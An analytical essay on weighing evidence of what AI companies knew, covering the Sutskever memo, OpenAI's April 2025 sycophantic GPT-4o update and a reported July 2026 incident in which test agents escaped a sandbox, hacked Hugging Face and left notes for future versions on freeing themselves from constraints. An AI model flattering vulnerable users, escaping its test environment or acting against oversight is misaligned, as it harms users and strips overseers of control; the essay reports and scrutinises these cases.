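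Sutskever's memo shows that he and three directors knew Murati had accused Altman of misreporting a colleague's opinion. If true, this was serious, because a safety review is of little use if executives can talk their way around it. But the memo doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI thought GPT-4 Turbo was unsafe. The five levels of knowledge can make it look like stronger evidence than it is. It meets four of them, because Sutskever recorded the accusation, believed it, and sent it to three directors who had the power to remove Altman and did so, with his support, on 17 November 2023. Passing the claim to three more people added no evidence for it.

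Altman returned five days later, and a committee of new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety. OpenAI didn't publish the full report, so outsiders can't see how the firm dealt with the claim about the safety board. The investigators interviewed Sutskever, who later said he was too removed from the process to judge it.

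### Witnesses who shared a source

Murati's own testimony is better evidence than the pages in which Sutskever repeated her claims, because she was speaking under oath about her own experience. She testified by video that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. But she was also the memo's main source, so her testimony and the memo are not independent of each other.

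Toner's evidence has some of the same weakness. Fortune (2026) reported her testimony that one starting point for the decision to remove Altman was Sutskever confiding his concerns. She also said that the directors had spoken of "a pattern of behavior", which is close to the wording on the memo's first page. A reader who treats Murati, Sutskever and Toner as three independent sources may be counting some of Murati's complaints three times. The Pinto story had the same problem, because one former Ford executive was a source for both the magazine article and much of the court evidence.

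The overlap is only partial. Toner and McCauley both said there had been concerns about Altman's truthfulness, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. They had dealt with Altman directly as board members, and Sutskever had his own reasons for distrust. Any of their accounts would count as independent support only if it described an incident the witness saw in person. General agreement that Altman was hard to trust shows that several colleagues distrusted him, but not that he lied about the safety board.

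One exchange from the trial became a joke online. While he was out as CEO, Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were moving "directionally good or bad", and she answered, "Sam this is very bad." The exchange is an almost ideal record because both writers are known, they wrote it at the time, and neither was repeating someone else's account. It shows how Murati saw the crisis that weekend, but not whether the memo was accurate.

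Altman testified, and in closing Eddy asked the jury to believe him, calling him a witness "whom all the documents corroborate", according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). That goes too far, given that Brockman had written that Musk would "correctly" accuse them of not being honest. Molo also overstated his case when he told jurors that the defendants could not win unless the jury trusted Altman, since they won on the dates.

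Sutskever's answers in 2025 also need some caution, because he had a reason to soften his accusations. His financial interest in OpenAI had grown since he left, and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. Heath noted that Sutskever's vested shares were worth $4 billion at the time of the firing. But admitting that he had not checked his claims made him look careless, and people rarely invent that about themselves. His account of where the screenshots came from is probably the most reliable evidence we have about the memo.

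Sutskever also wrote the board a similar memo criticising Brockman. Its sources might show whether he relied on Murati for those criticisms too, or drew on what he had seen himself. His lawyers had a copy but had not given it to Musk's side by the time of the deposition, and the two sides' lawyers argued over whether anyone had asked for it.

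## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025: testers' doubts and the launch

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because it was too flattering. Some of its own testers had said before the launch that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI publicly explained what its staff had seen and why they went ahead, so readers don't have to rely on second-hand accusations like those in Sutskever's memo. Lawyers for people who died or became delusional while using ChatGPT now argue that the company knew its product was dangerous.

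AI researchers call the fault sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The dates come from OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

- **March 2025.** Altman and other leaders receive puzzling emails from people who say ChatGPT understands them as nobody ever has. Altman forwards the emails to a few lieutenants and asks them to look into it. Late in the month OpenAI updates GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, with a version known internally as GG.
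- **24–25 April.** OpenAI rolls out the next version, HH.
- **27 April.** After a weekend of complaints, the company decides to withdraw HH. Late that night, staff change the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, to tone it down.
- **28 April.** OpenAI begins putting GG back, which takes about a day.
- **29 April and 2 May.** OpenAI publishes a short explanation and then the full post-mortem.

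### What the decision-makers had before them

In its post-mortem, OpenAI traces the fault to training. The model answers a prompt, OpenAI scores the answer using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For HH, engineers added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

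Before the launch, the people deciding had four kinds of evidence:

1. Offline tests, which measure a model on fixed sets of questions, "generally looked good".
2. In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small number of users and compare the results, people seemed to like HH.
3. Safety tests looked mainly for ways a malicious person could use the model to do harm, though they also covered questions about suicide and health. HH was among the versions that scored highest on safety and intelligence, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.
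4. Expert testers had spent time talking to the model, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some thought its behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style.

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. Its published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", and researchers were studying emotional reliance, but none of that work had become part of the launch process. Its rival Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022, so OpenAI could have built one too.

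OpenAI said it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users had responded well, and a week later it called that decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI wrote the post-mortem while memories were fresh and more than three months before the best-known lawsuit, but it chose what to include and published no test results or messages. The post-mortem is most believable where it embarrasses the company, by admitting that the testers had doubts, that the decision-makers heard them, and that nobody had measured flattery. Its claim that the testers had not "explicitly flagged" sycophancy helps the company, so that claim needs independent support.

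### What insiders told The New York Times

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with OpenAI's approval and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. Their account agrees with the post-mortem on the main points. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off, but OpenAI launched it because it had done well with users.

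The accounts may conflict over sycophancy. Three employees said Model Behavior created a Slack channel to discuss the problem. The article mentions the channel before it describes the launch decision, but doesn't say when it was created. If staff opened it before 24 April, "not explicitly flagged" is true only in a narrow sense, for instance if testers complained about flattery on Slack but left it out of a formal report. If they opened it after users complained, the two accounts are compatible.

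Four employees also said that users in the A/B test were more likely to come back to HH every day. The post-mortem says such tests measure usage patterns, but doesn't give HH's result. This matters because keeping a flattering model for the extra visits is worse than keeping it in the belief that people found it helpful. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company watches whether users return because it shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

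In a post on X, Altman complained that ChatGPT had become "too sycophant-y and annoying" over "the last couple of" updates, which included GG. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to GG anyway because an older version would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. In its post-mortem, OpenAI told users only that they now had an earlier version "with more balanced responses". That could be true if GG flattered people less than HH, but OpenAI left out Altman's admission.

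In the same post-mortem, OpenAI warned that sycophancy could raise concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. From 2 May, it had therefore acknowledged the danger in writing while running a version covered by its chief executive's complaint. This makes the evidence that OpenAI knew of a risk stronger for the months after the withdrawal than for the launch of HH. In its defence, the company had promised further work on the model's training and system prompt, and in August it replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less sycophantic.

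The evidence reaches different levels of knowledge, and about different things:

| Evidence | Highest level it supports | What the person knew about |
|---|---|---|
| Testers' remark that HH "felt" off | People weighed it in the decision | A problem with the model's manner |
| Slack channel on sycophancy | Someone believed it, before the launch only if the channel is that old | Flattery |
| Users' emails in March | Someone told a person with authority | Strange conversations with earlier versions |
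| Altman's post about "the last couple of" updates | A person with authority believed it | Flattery in GG as well as HH |
| The return to GG | People weighed it in a decision, if the reporters' sources are right | Flattery, set against better maths and coding |

The fifth level, saying otherwise in public, is harder to establish. When HH came out, Altman announced that OpenAI had "improved both intelligence and personality". The Model Behavior team disagreed about the personality, but neither account shows that Altman knew of its disagreement. He could also have cited the users who preferred HH to support his claim.

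### Was "felt off" a warning?

The testers were right about HH, so their remark sounds more prophetic than it was. According to a member of Model Behavior, the team thought HH was too eager to keep a conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. The plaintiffs in the lawsuits blame these traits for feeding delusions. But neither account describes a tester predicting that someone would lose touch with reality or asking OpenAI to cancel the launch. By contrast, the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch named the part that might fail and recommended waiting.

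It would help to know how often testers complained. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year. If every update had felt off to some tester, the decision-makers would have learned very little from the remark about HH. If testers rarely objected, the decision-makers had more reason to stop and find out what was wrong.

Other information inside the company made the remark more worrying. In autumn 2024, OpenAI researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. The study couldn't show that heavy use caused the harm, since lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. But someone who had read it, seen Altman's emails and heard that HH brought people back more often would have had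 good reason to worry about a model that felt too eager to please.

Neither account shows that any one person had put all this together before the launch. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI later began to connect the study, the failed update and the users' emails. A court that accepted collective knowledge could combine what different employees knew and attribute it to the company, but a historian should be more cautious. The testers warned of a flattering product, and the people responsible most likely recognized the link to psychosis and suicide only later.

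OpenAI is less convincing when it suggests that it was slow to notice people relying on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. In 2020, its staff argued in memos and on Slack about Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to create AI companions. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, tested how the technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

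Krueger made that statement in 2025, when the deaths were widely known, but her tests and the memos date from years earlier. They concerned an older model, and OpenAI eventually stopped working with Replika, so managers did not simply ignore the problem. The memos would still be better evidence that people at OpenAI understood the danger to vulnerable users than the testers' comment that the model "felt off".

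### How the lawsuits plead that OpenAI "knew"

In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve lawsuits against OpenAI. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about harming themselves. The request for coordination describes eight cases, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026)). Florida sued separately in June, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims.

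Injured users can win some claims without proving that the developer knew of a risk. *Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, a 2026 complaint by Tech Justice Law, sets out California's two tests for a defective design: whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and whether its risks outweighed its benefits. It also alleges several times that OpenAI "knew or should have known" something, and "should have known" can be proved without any internal record. But the complaint also asserts that OpenAI did know.

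Michael Lines, who has bipolar disorder, talked to GPT-4o for weeks while believing that he was Jesus Christ, according to the complaint. He survived a suicide attempt in late March 2025, about four weeks before OpenAI released HH, so the testers' doubts about HH can't show what the company knew about the versions he had been using. The same is true of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died before HH's release and whose parents brought the best-known case. The Florida Attorney General's *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026) dates his death to the day of an Altman interview that appeared as a podcast on 15 April.

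Both complaints quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's short explanation of 29 April, said this about the April update. Altman's remark about "the last couple of" updates extends the admission to GG. Raine could have used GG in his last weeks, and Lines for a few days at most. OpenAI kept changing GPT-4o under the same name, so a claim that OpenAI knew it was dangerous has to specify a version and a date.

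Tech Justice Law also cites even later evidence of what OpenAI knew, the company's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI published that estimate in October 2025, seven months after Lines's suicide attempt, from an analysis it ran after releasing GPT-5. The lawyers also miscalculated, saying that 0.07% of 800 million users is 800,000 people when it is 560,000. Even the correct number doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT had harmed, because many of its 800 million users would already be ill.

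The lawyers also argue that OpenAI's systems stored Lines's conversations, including his diagnosis, and automatically scored messages for risk. The stored chats are a record of danger, but possibly no employee ever read them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not for signs of self-harm or distress. The chats may show what OpenAI could have found out, but to show that someone knew about Lines, his lawyers would need evidence that the system alerted an employee.

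The Raine complaint, as quoted by the law firm Tyson & Mendes, makes the more precise allegation that OpenAI launched GPT-4o despite knowing that its features "would endanger minors and other vulnerable users without safety guardrails". Because the allegation is specific about the features and the people at risk, a dated internal record could prove it or seriously weaken it.

### Jan Leike's remark about "shiny products"

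Tech Justice Law wrote near the start of the Lines complaint that "Defendants knew their product was dangerous". The next sentence quotes a warning that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Jan Leike posted that warning on X on 17 May 2024, after resigning from OpenAI. He had helped lead its superalignment team, which worked on keeping future AI systems under human control.

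The complaint then says that Altman promised to do more but "did not follow through", and "instead" rushed GPT-4o to market. This suggests that Altman launched the model after hearing the warning, but OpenAI had launched it on 13 May, four days before Leike's post. The complaint gives the correct order about 25 pages later.

Leike was well placed to judge how OpenAI treated safety research. According to the Florida Attorney General, the company promised the superalignment team 20% of its computing power and gave it 1% to 2%. But Leike did not mention flattery, delusions or suicide in the post, and left eleven months before HH. The post shows that a senior insider believed the company had its priorities wrong. To infer that OpenAI knew of the defect Lines alleges, a reader would need a record in which someone at the company connected GPT-4o's behaviour with harm to people like Lines.

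Florida's lawyers found a stronger record of Leike's views, an email to OpenAI's board that the New Yorker quoted in April 2026. In it, Leike wrote that the company put product and revenue first and AI capabilities second, "with alignment and safety coming third". The email went to people with authority over Altman, so it reaches the third level of knowledge, but only about the company's priorities. The complaint doesn't date the email, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4o existed when Leike wrote to the board.

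Florida also quotes William Saunders, who had worked on Leike's team, saying that OpenAI prioritised "newer, shinier products". His agreement with Leike is weaker evidence than it would be from someone in another part of the company. The lawyers say in a footnote, without a source, that the rushed review of GPT-4o caused Leike and Sutskever to leave. The dates are consistent with this, but Leike's email describes a much broader disagreement.

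The complaints have better evidence that OpenAI rushed its testing. It tested GPT-4o for about a week in May 2024 so that it could launch a day before Google's new model, and the team responsible for catastrophic risks later conceded that the process was "squeezed". But that team tested for dangers such as biological weapons, and a year later OpenAI still had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. More time for the same tests would probably not have revealed the sycophancy, though longer hands-on use might have.

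General criticism can still support a claim of negligence. If a senior employee has told a company that safety comes third, the company has less excuse for not having a sycophancy test, and a jury might see its failure to build one as indifference. The Florida complaint stretches this kind of evidence much further. Its section headed "OpenAI and Altman Know ChatGPT's Dangers But Ignore Them" quotes Altman saying in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT existed, that AI would probably lead to the end of the world.

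### OpenAI's answers and the 2026 record

After Raine's parents sued in August 2025, OpenAI expressed sympathy and pointed to GPT-5, which it said had reduced sycophancy and unhealthy emotional reliance, according to the Daily Journal. It also acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, which helps explain how the product failed but doesn't establish when OpenAI discovered the problem. Altman later wrote that serious problems could arise for "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states".

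In a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence concerns one user's intentions and wouldn't answer the separate claims about sycophancy, because a company can know that its product tends to encourage dangerous ideas without knowing what any particular user will do.

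Two early rulings in the ChatGPT cases did not decide what OpenAI knew. Judge Stephen Murphy approved coordinating the California cases and put them on hold until they had a trial judge (MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026)). In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause or dismiss a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother and himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. Seeborg doubted that a related state case would settle the matter, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

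Much of the internal material in the Florida complaint comes from press reports, and the state's lawyers allege everything except OpenAI's public statements "upon information and belief". One message they quote may support the accusation in Sutskever's memo. They write that in 2023 Altman said a new model did not need a safety review, citing legal advice. When asked about this, OpenAI's general counsel replied, "ugh … confused where sam got that impression." If this is the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, the reply is better evidence than the memo because it comes from the person whose advice Altman was citing. But the exchange concerns a model released before GPT-4o.

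The most useful records on the April update would be the Slack channel and the messages in which managers approved HH. The channel's first messages would show whether the Model Behavior team had named the problem before the launch, and the approval messages would show who overruled the team and what that person had read.

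## OpenAI's internal security warnings before the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. In September, The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed executives months earlier about weak monitoring of tests, and that the executives had replied that testing had to proceed quickly. The reporters described the emails but did not publish them in full, so outsiders know less about these warnings than about the testers' doubts over GPT-4o, although the accusation here is more serious.

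### The intrusion and its early signs

The models escaped during cybersecurity evaluations, which test how well a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. OpenAI ran these in a sandbox meant to be cut off from the internet and its own network. It had disabled some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' true abilities. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the break-in resulted unintentionally from the models' attempts to solve the tests. A research model that OpenAI used only internally did most of it, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The models also got into OpenAI's own research systems. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, adds that they reached a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user of another service.

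The earliest dated warnings come from OpenAI's report, released on 26 August. Around the end of May, according to Sabin, an internal team saw agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) communicating in an unplanned way and going online when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents. On-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did not realise their models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face disclosed in July that unknown AI models had hacked it.

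The June alert reached on-call staff who could apparently have stopped the test and who considered doing so. That meets the fourth level of knowledge, but only for those staff, and they knew of odd behaviour inside OpenAI's network, not an attack on another company. Their decision would look worse if they had heard what the other team saw in May, but Sabin's account does not establish whether they had.

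OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", but only "with the benefit of hindsight". This qualification is reasonable for the May sightings, which may have looked like one oddity among many. It is less convincing for the alert, because OpenAI's own tool had flagged the activity at the time.

The agents had done more than OpenAI's staff noticed. *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (CNA, 2026), a Reuters story, cites researchers who found that the agents had hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and probed the site as early as May. The researchers' findings became public in September, so they help establish when the agents acted, but not when anyone at OpenAI learned of it.

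### What the reporters read and what they were told

The New York Times published its article on 29 September. 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a long Chinese account of the article, reports that a day earlier OpenAI said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because researchers had raised safety concerns. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) contains the article's opening paragraphs in English. The main claims in those paragraphs rest on different evidence.

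| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Two employees worried that OpenAI wasn't appropriately monitoring its newest models during tests | Emails that the reporters read |
| Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models came out on time | Unclear: the reporters may have read the reply or only heard about it |
| OpenAI added no security protocols | What the employees told the reporters anonymously |
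| The employees "were ignored" | The reporters' own summary, which the headline repeats |

The executives' reply matters most, but its source is the hardest to establish. The reporters refer to "exchanges" between employees and executives, which suggests that they read both sides. If an executive wrote the reply in an email, it shows that someone with authority received the warning and weighed it against a release date. The reply is weaker evidence if an employee was recalling a conversation, because it then depends on the memory of someone who lost the argument.

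"Ignored" is the wrong word for a warning that received an answer. It makes the executives sound careless, but it also allows them the excuse that they didn't know, which an executive who answered that the schedule came first could not use. The two employees' own description was milder than the headline. According to 凤凰网, they said that whenever staff raised such problems, the company either disregarded them or acted too slowly.

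Their statement that OpenAI added no protocols deserves some weight, because they would probably have noticed a change in the tests they worked on, though they might not have heard about a change another team made.

Each retelling went a little further. According to 凤凰网's headline, the executives chose to ignore the warning. The AI-generated summary in the Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) says they ignored it "to meet release deadlines", which presents a reported reply as their motive. All of these versions come from the same article, so they count as one source.

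Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, predicted that the headline would be "Exhibit One" in any lawsuit over the agents and compared it to the Ford Pinto scandal. A judge would normally exclude the headline as hearsay, so a lawyer would need the emails themselves. The Pinto comparison also helps Marcus's case less than it seems to, because the jury in the best-known Pinto lawsuit never saw Ford's famous memo.

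### What the public has not seen

Several missing pieces could change what the emails prove:

- **The full text.** The reporters wrote that the employees wanted monitoring "to gauge the technology's sophistication and to secure the models". Securing a model could mean stopping it from escaping or stopping a thief from copying it.
- **The dates.** "Months before" the models went rogue could fall on either side of the May sightings. An email from April would be a forecast, while one from June might describe something that colleagues had just watched happen.
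- **The recipients.** The reporters mention only "top executives". Employees told them that Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily decisions on security and that Altman was not deeply involved. That doesn't establish who received these emails.
- **The replies.** An executive may have written one line about the schedule, or a page of reasons that included the schedule.
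- **Other warnings.** The two employees said staff had raised concerns about testing for months. The reporters also read messages in which staff asked whether the software that OpenAI used for daily security work had flaws. Frequent warnings would make it harder for executives to say they had missed the problem, but would also make any one email less likely to stand out.
- **The measures considered.** OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the guardrails it uses on its released products would have detected the incident as unsafe. If the employees had asked for those guardrails in tests, the executives turned down a remedy that the company already had.

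OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Times that the company takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. Pusateri also acknowledged that OpenAI needed to move faster, and said it had slowed some AI development to strengthen security in research and testing. In 凤凰网's account of the response, Pusateri neither disputed the emails nor explained the executives' answer.

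### Reuters on the earlier complaints

Some OpenAI staff had raised security concerns before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, five people familiar with the matter told Reuters in *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a November report republished by AsiaOne. Staff took their concerns to top leaders and the board, and some came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

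Staff mainly complained that people could steal OpenAI's secrets. The company stored most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access could see details of projects unrelated to their job. It also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. Staff argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get hold of sensitive information fairly easily.

OpenAI answered that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, strictly controlled repositories, and that the shared repository does not contain model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme "identifying risks and responding decisively". One source told Reuters that Thibault Sottiaux, an executive, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers onto security infrastructure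 in August. The reassignment was a substantial response, but it came after the intrusion and does not show how managers had treated the earlier complaints.

Reuters bases its account of the early complaints on what five people said, whereas the Times reporters had read the two employees' emails. Five is a reasonable number of sources, and telling the board would meet the third level of knowledge. But the five spoke to Reuters after federal agents had charged an OpenAI engineer, in October, with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. AsiaOne's article opens with former employees who were not surprised by the device, but hindsight bias makes it easy to react that way. Minutes of a 2022 board meeting would be much better evidence of what the directors heard.

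### Did the warnings concern the failure that occurred?

Most of the complaints Reuters described were about letting too many employees read the code, which makes it easier for a dishonest employee to steal it. The Hugging Face intrusion involved a different weakness, since it began with models getting out of a test.

One complaint may be more closely related to the intrusion. According to the news site Radar Digital, three sources told Reuters that researchers' changes to OpenAI's internal testing tools had not always gone through regular security reviews. OpenAI says it now carries out such reviews periodically. If the unreviewed tools included the sandbox, someone had warned about the system that failed. A reader would need the name of the tool and the date of the complaint to establish that.

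The Times also reported that some outside researchers had struggled to get OpenAI's attention. In July, the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI about a flaw that could have exposed employees' Slack messages. Stuckey disparaged the researchers' effort, then apologised, and the company paid them $6,500. In September, the nonprofit Objective-See Foundation reported a way for an attacker on a compromised device to read a ChatGPT user's chats. The foundation's Patrick Wardle said the report stalled until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company.

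Both cases support the reporters' broader claim that OpenAI was slow to act on security reports. But they concern outsiders breaking in, and according to the reporters' timeline, both came after the executives had answered the two employees.

The two employees' emails match the July failure more closely, though only part of it. They wrote about monitoring, and OpenAI failed to realise in time what the models were doing, but the sandbox also failed to hold the models. The employees seem to have been right about monitoring, because in September OpenAI disclosed that models had gone online without permission on other occasions and nobody had noticed at the time. On 27 June, however, the monitoring did produce an alert and staff let the test continue, so better monitoring would have helped only if somebody had acted on its alerts.

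In the material that reporters quoted or paraphrased, the employees did not predict an escape, let alone an attack on another company. The emails, as reported, were much less specific than Boisjoly's warning about the shuttle's joints. On the present evidence, OpenAI's executives probably knew that two employees thought the tests were poorly monitored. That is serious, but it is not the same as knowing that the models were likely to break out.

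Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that models reached outside systems during tests. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, a contractor had wrongly given the models internet access in the Meta case and three of the Anthropic cases. These failures make it more believable that OpenAI's executives underestimated the danger, but they don't explain why the executives put the schedule first after two employees had written to them about the danger.

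### How the attorneys general reached "on notice"

The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the attorneys general of fourteen other states wrote to Altman on 3 August, eight weeks before the Times article. They asserted that OpenAI "was also on notice of the risks" and that "multiple red flags" had preceded the intrusion. In law, a company is generally on notice if it has enough information that a reasonable person would look into the danger, even if nobody there believed harm would follow.

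The attorneys general supported the claim with three passages from a single Reuters story of 24 July:

1. An agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could free themselves from OpenAI's internal constraints.
2. In some earlier tests, monitoring systems "had been disconnected".
3. Four people said that OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once, which produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up.

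The first two passages describe events during tests. Those events put OpenAI on notice only if someone there learned of them before the intrusion, and the attorneys general didn't say who found the notes or when. An agent could have written the notes in the spring without anyone finding them until investigators reviewed the files in late July. It is also unclear who or what disconnected the monitoring. The employees in the third passage must have known at the time that they were struggling with a heavy workload, but that didn't warn them that models might escape, and the letter doesn't mention anyone reporting the workload to a manager.

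The attorneys general wrote to make OpenAI preserve its records, and they said only that the company "may have violated" the law. OpenAI's technical report then strengthened their claim considerably. A lawyer arguing that the company was on notice would start with the May sightings and the June alert, since OpenAI itself gave their dates, and then use the two employees' emails to argue that executives had been told about the problem.

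### The records investigators want

In the letter, the attorneys general told OpenAI to keep all materials on concerns about safeguards in model testing, including calls for more human monitoring. This request seems to cover the two employees' emails, which were not yet public at the time. They also warned of penalties for failing to preserve records. If OpenAI has deleted relevant messages since 3 August, it can hardly argue that it did not foresee a legal dispute.

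Later that month, Alabama's Attorney General used the state's consumer protection powers to compel answers. The *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation Subpoena Duces Tecum* contains sixteen requests, several of which concern questions the reporting left open.

| What OpenAI must provide | Question it could settle |
|---|---|
| Materials on its discovery or awareness of the July intrusion | Did anyone suspect OpenAI's models before Hugging Face disclosed the hack? |
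| A description of the safety measures during the test, with the related documents | What monitoring was running, and what had staff turned off? |
| The names of everyone who raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing, with the related documents | Who wrote the warnings, when, to whom, and how many were there? |
| Documents on other unauthorised intrusions by its models | Did anyone notice the activity against Hugging Face in May? |
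| Any notes that agents left for future versions of themselves, and the steps OpenAI took | Did staff find the notes before July? |
| Policies for keeping tests safe, and concerns about missing policies | Did executives consider better monitoring, and why did they decide against it? |

The request for names is probably the most valuable, because it has no start date and covers every kind of model test. A full answer would show whether the two emails were rare or whether staff complained constantly. The request also creates a risk for staff, because OpenAI has to compile a list of everyone who complained, which could include the Times's anonymous sources. The attorneys general demanded in their August letter that OpenAI not punish protected whistleblowing, but that demand alone gives staff little security.

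Alabama's instructions should make gaps in the files easier to interpret. If OpenAI withholds a document as privileged, it must still list the author, every recipient, the date and the subject. That entry could show that a warning went to a particular executive, even if investigators never read the warning itself. If someone destroyed a document, OpenAI must explain who did it, when, how and why.

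The subpoena addresses the fifth level of knowledge, saying otherwise in public, less directly, although a deceptive-practices case would probably depend on it. None of the sixteen requests specifically covers OpenAI's earlier public statements about the safety of its testing. Alabama can find the published statements itself, but it would need drafts and approval messages to learn whether the people who made those statements had heard the warnings.

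The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, is also investigating. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. OpenAI's incident files could show how far up the company the June alert went. The FTC subpoenaed both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it may also be able to compare how their managers responded to similar warnings and judge whether OpenAI's response was unusual.

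The FTC has since demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). If those people include the executives who answered the two employees, investigators could ask them how they understood the warning, which may not be clear even from the full emails.

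## A procedure for judging a leak from an AI company

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November that both companies had models so powerful that many employees no longer believed they could be released safely. The article, for the news site Axios, drew on more than two dozen sources who knew about the companies' internal debates. It is alarming and recent, and it quotes no internal document, so it makes a demanding test for the procedure that the older cases suggest:

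1. Authenticate the record and check that nobody has altered it.
2. Identify the author, the author's role and the intended audience.
3. Find out who selected the record, from how many, and why.
4. Obtain the whole text and the replies.
5. Date it, and work out what people at the company knew by then.
6. Compare it with what the company was telling the public.
7. Look for records that point the other way.
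8. Claim only the level of knowledge that the evidence supports.
9. Name the record that would change the verdict.

The early steps take little effort and can end the inquiry. If an email proves to be forged, for example, there is no need to date it. Outsiders will seldom complete all nine steps. A step they can't complete limits what they may claim at step 8, but it doesn't make the record worthless.

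### Who is speaking, and to whom

Convincing jargon no longer helps to authenticate a memo, because a language model can write a plausible one in seconds. Better evidence is a second copy that came out by another route, or confirmation from the company, as Meta gave for its chatbot rules. Readers of the Axios article have to trust that the reporter checked who the sources were. Both companies replied, and neither denied in the quoted remarks that staff were afraid. This mildly supports the claim of fear, since a spokesperson may just prefer to talk about something else.

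The number of Anthropic and OpenAI employees among the sources could be well below two dozen, because the sources' roles are unclear. Mills attributed the fear that executives will choose profits over safety to researchers and employees with "direct knowledge" of what releasing the models would mean. The complaint that executives are out of touch came from employees of "frontier AI" companies, who may not all work at Anthropic or OpenAI. People outside the two companies also described the debate over whether to train new models.

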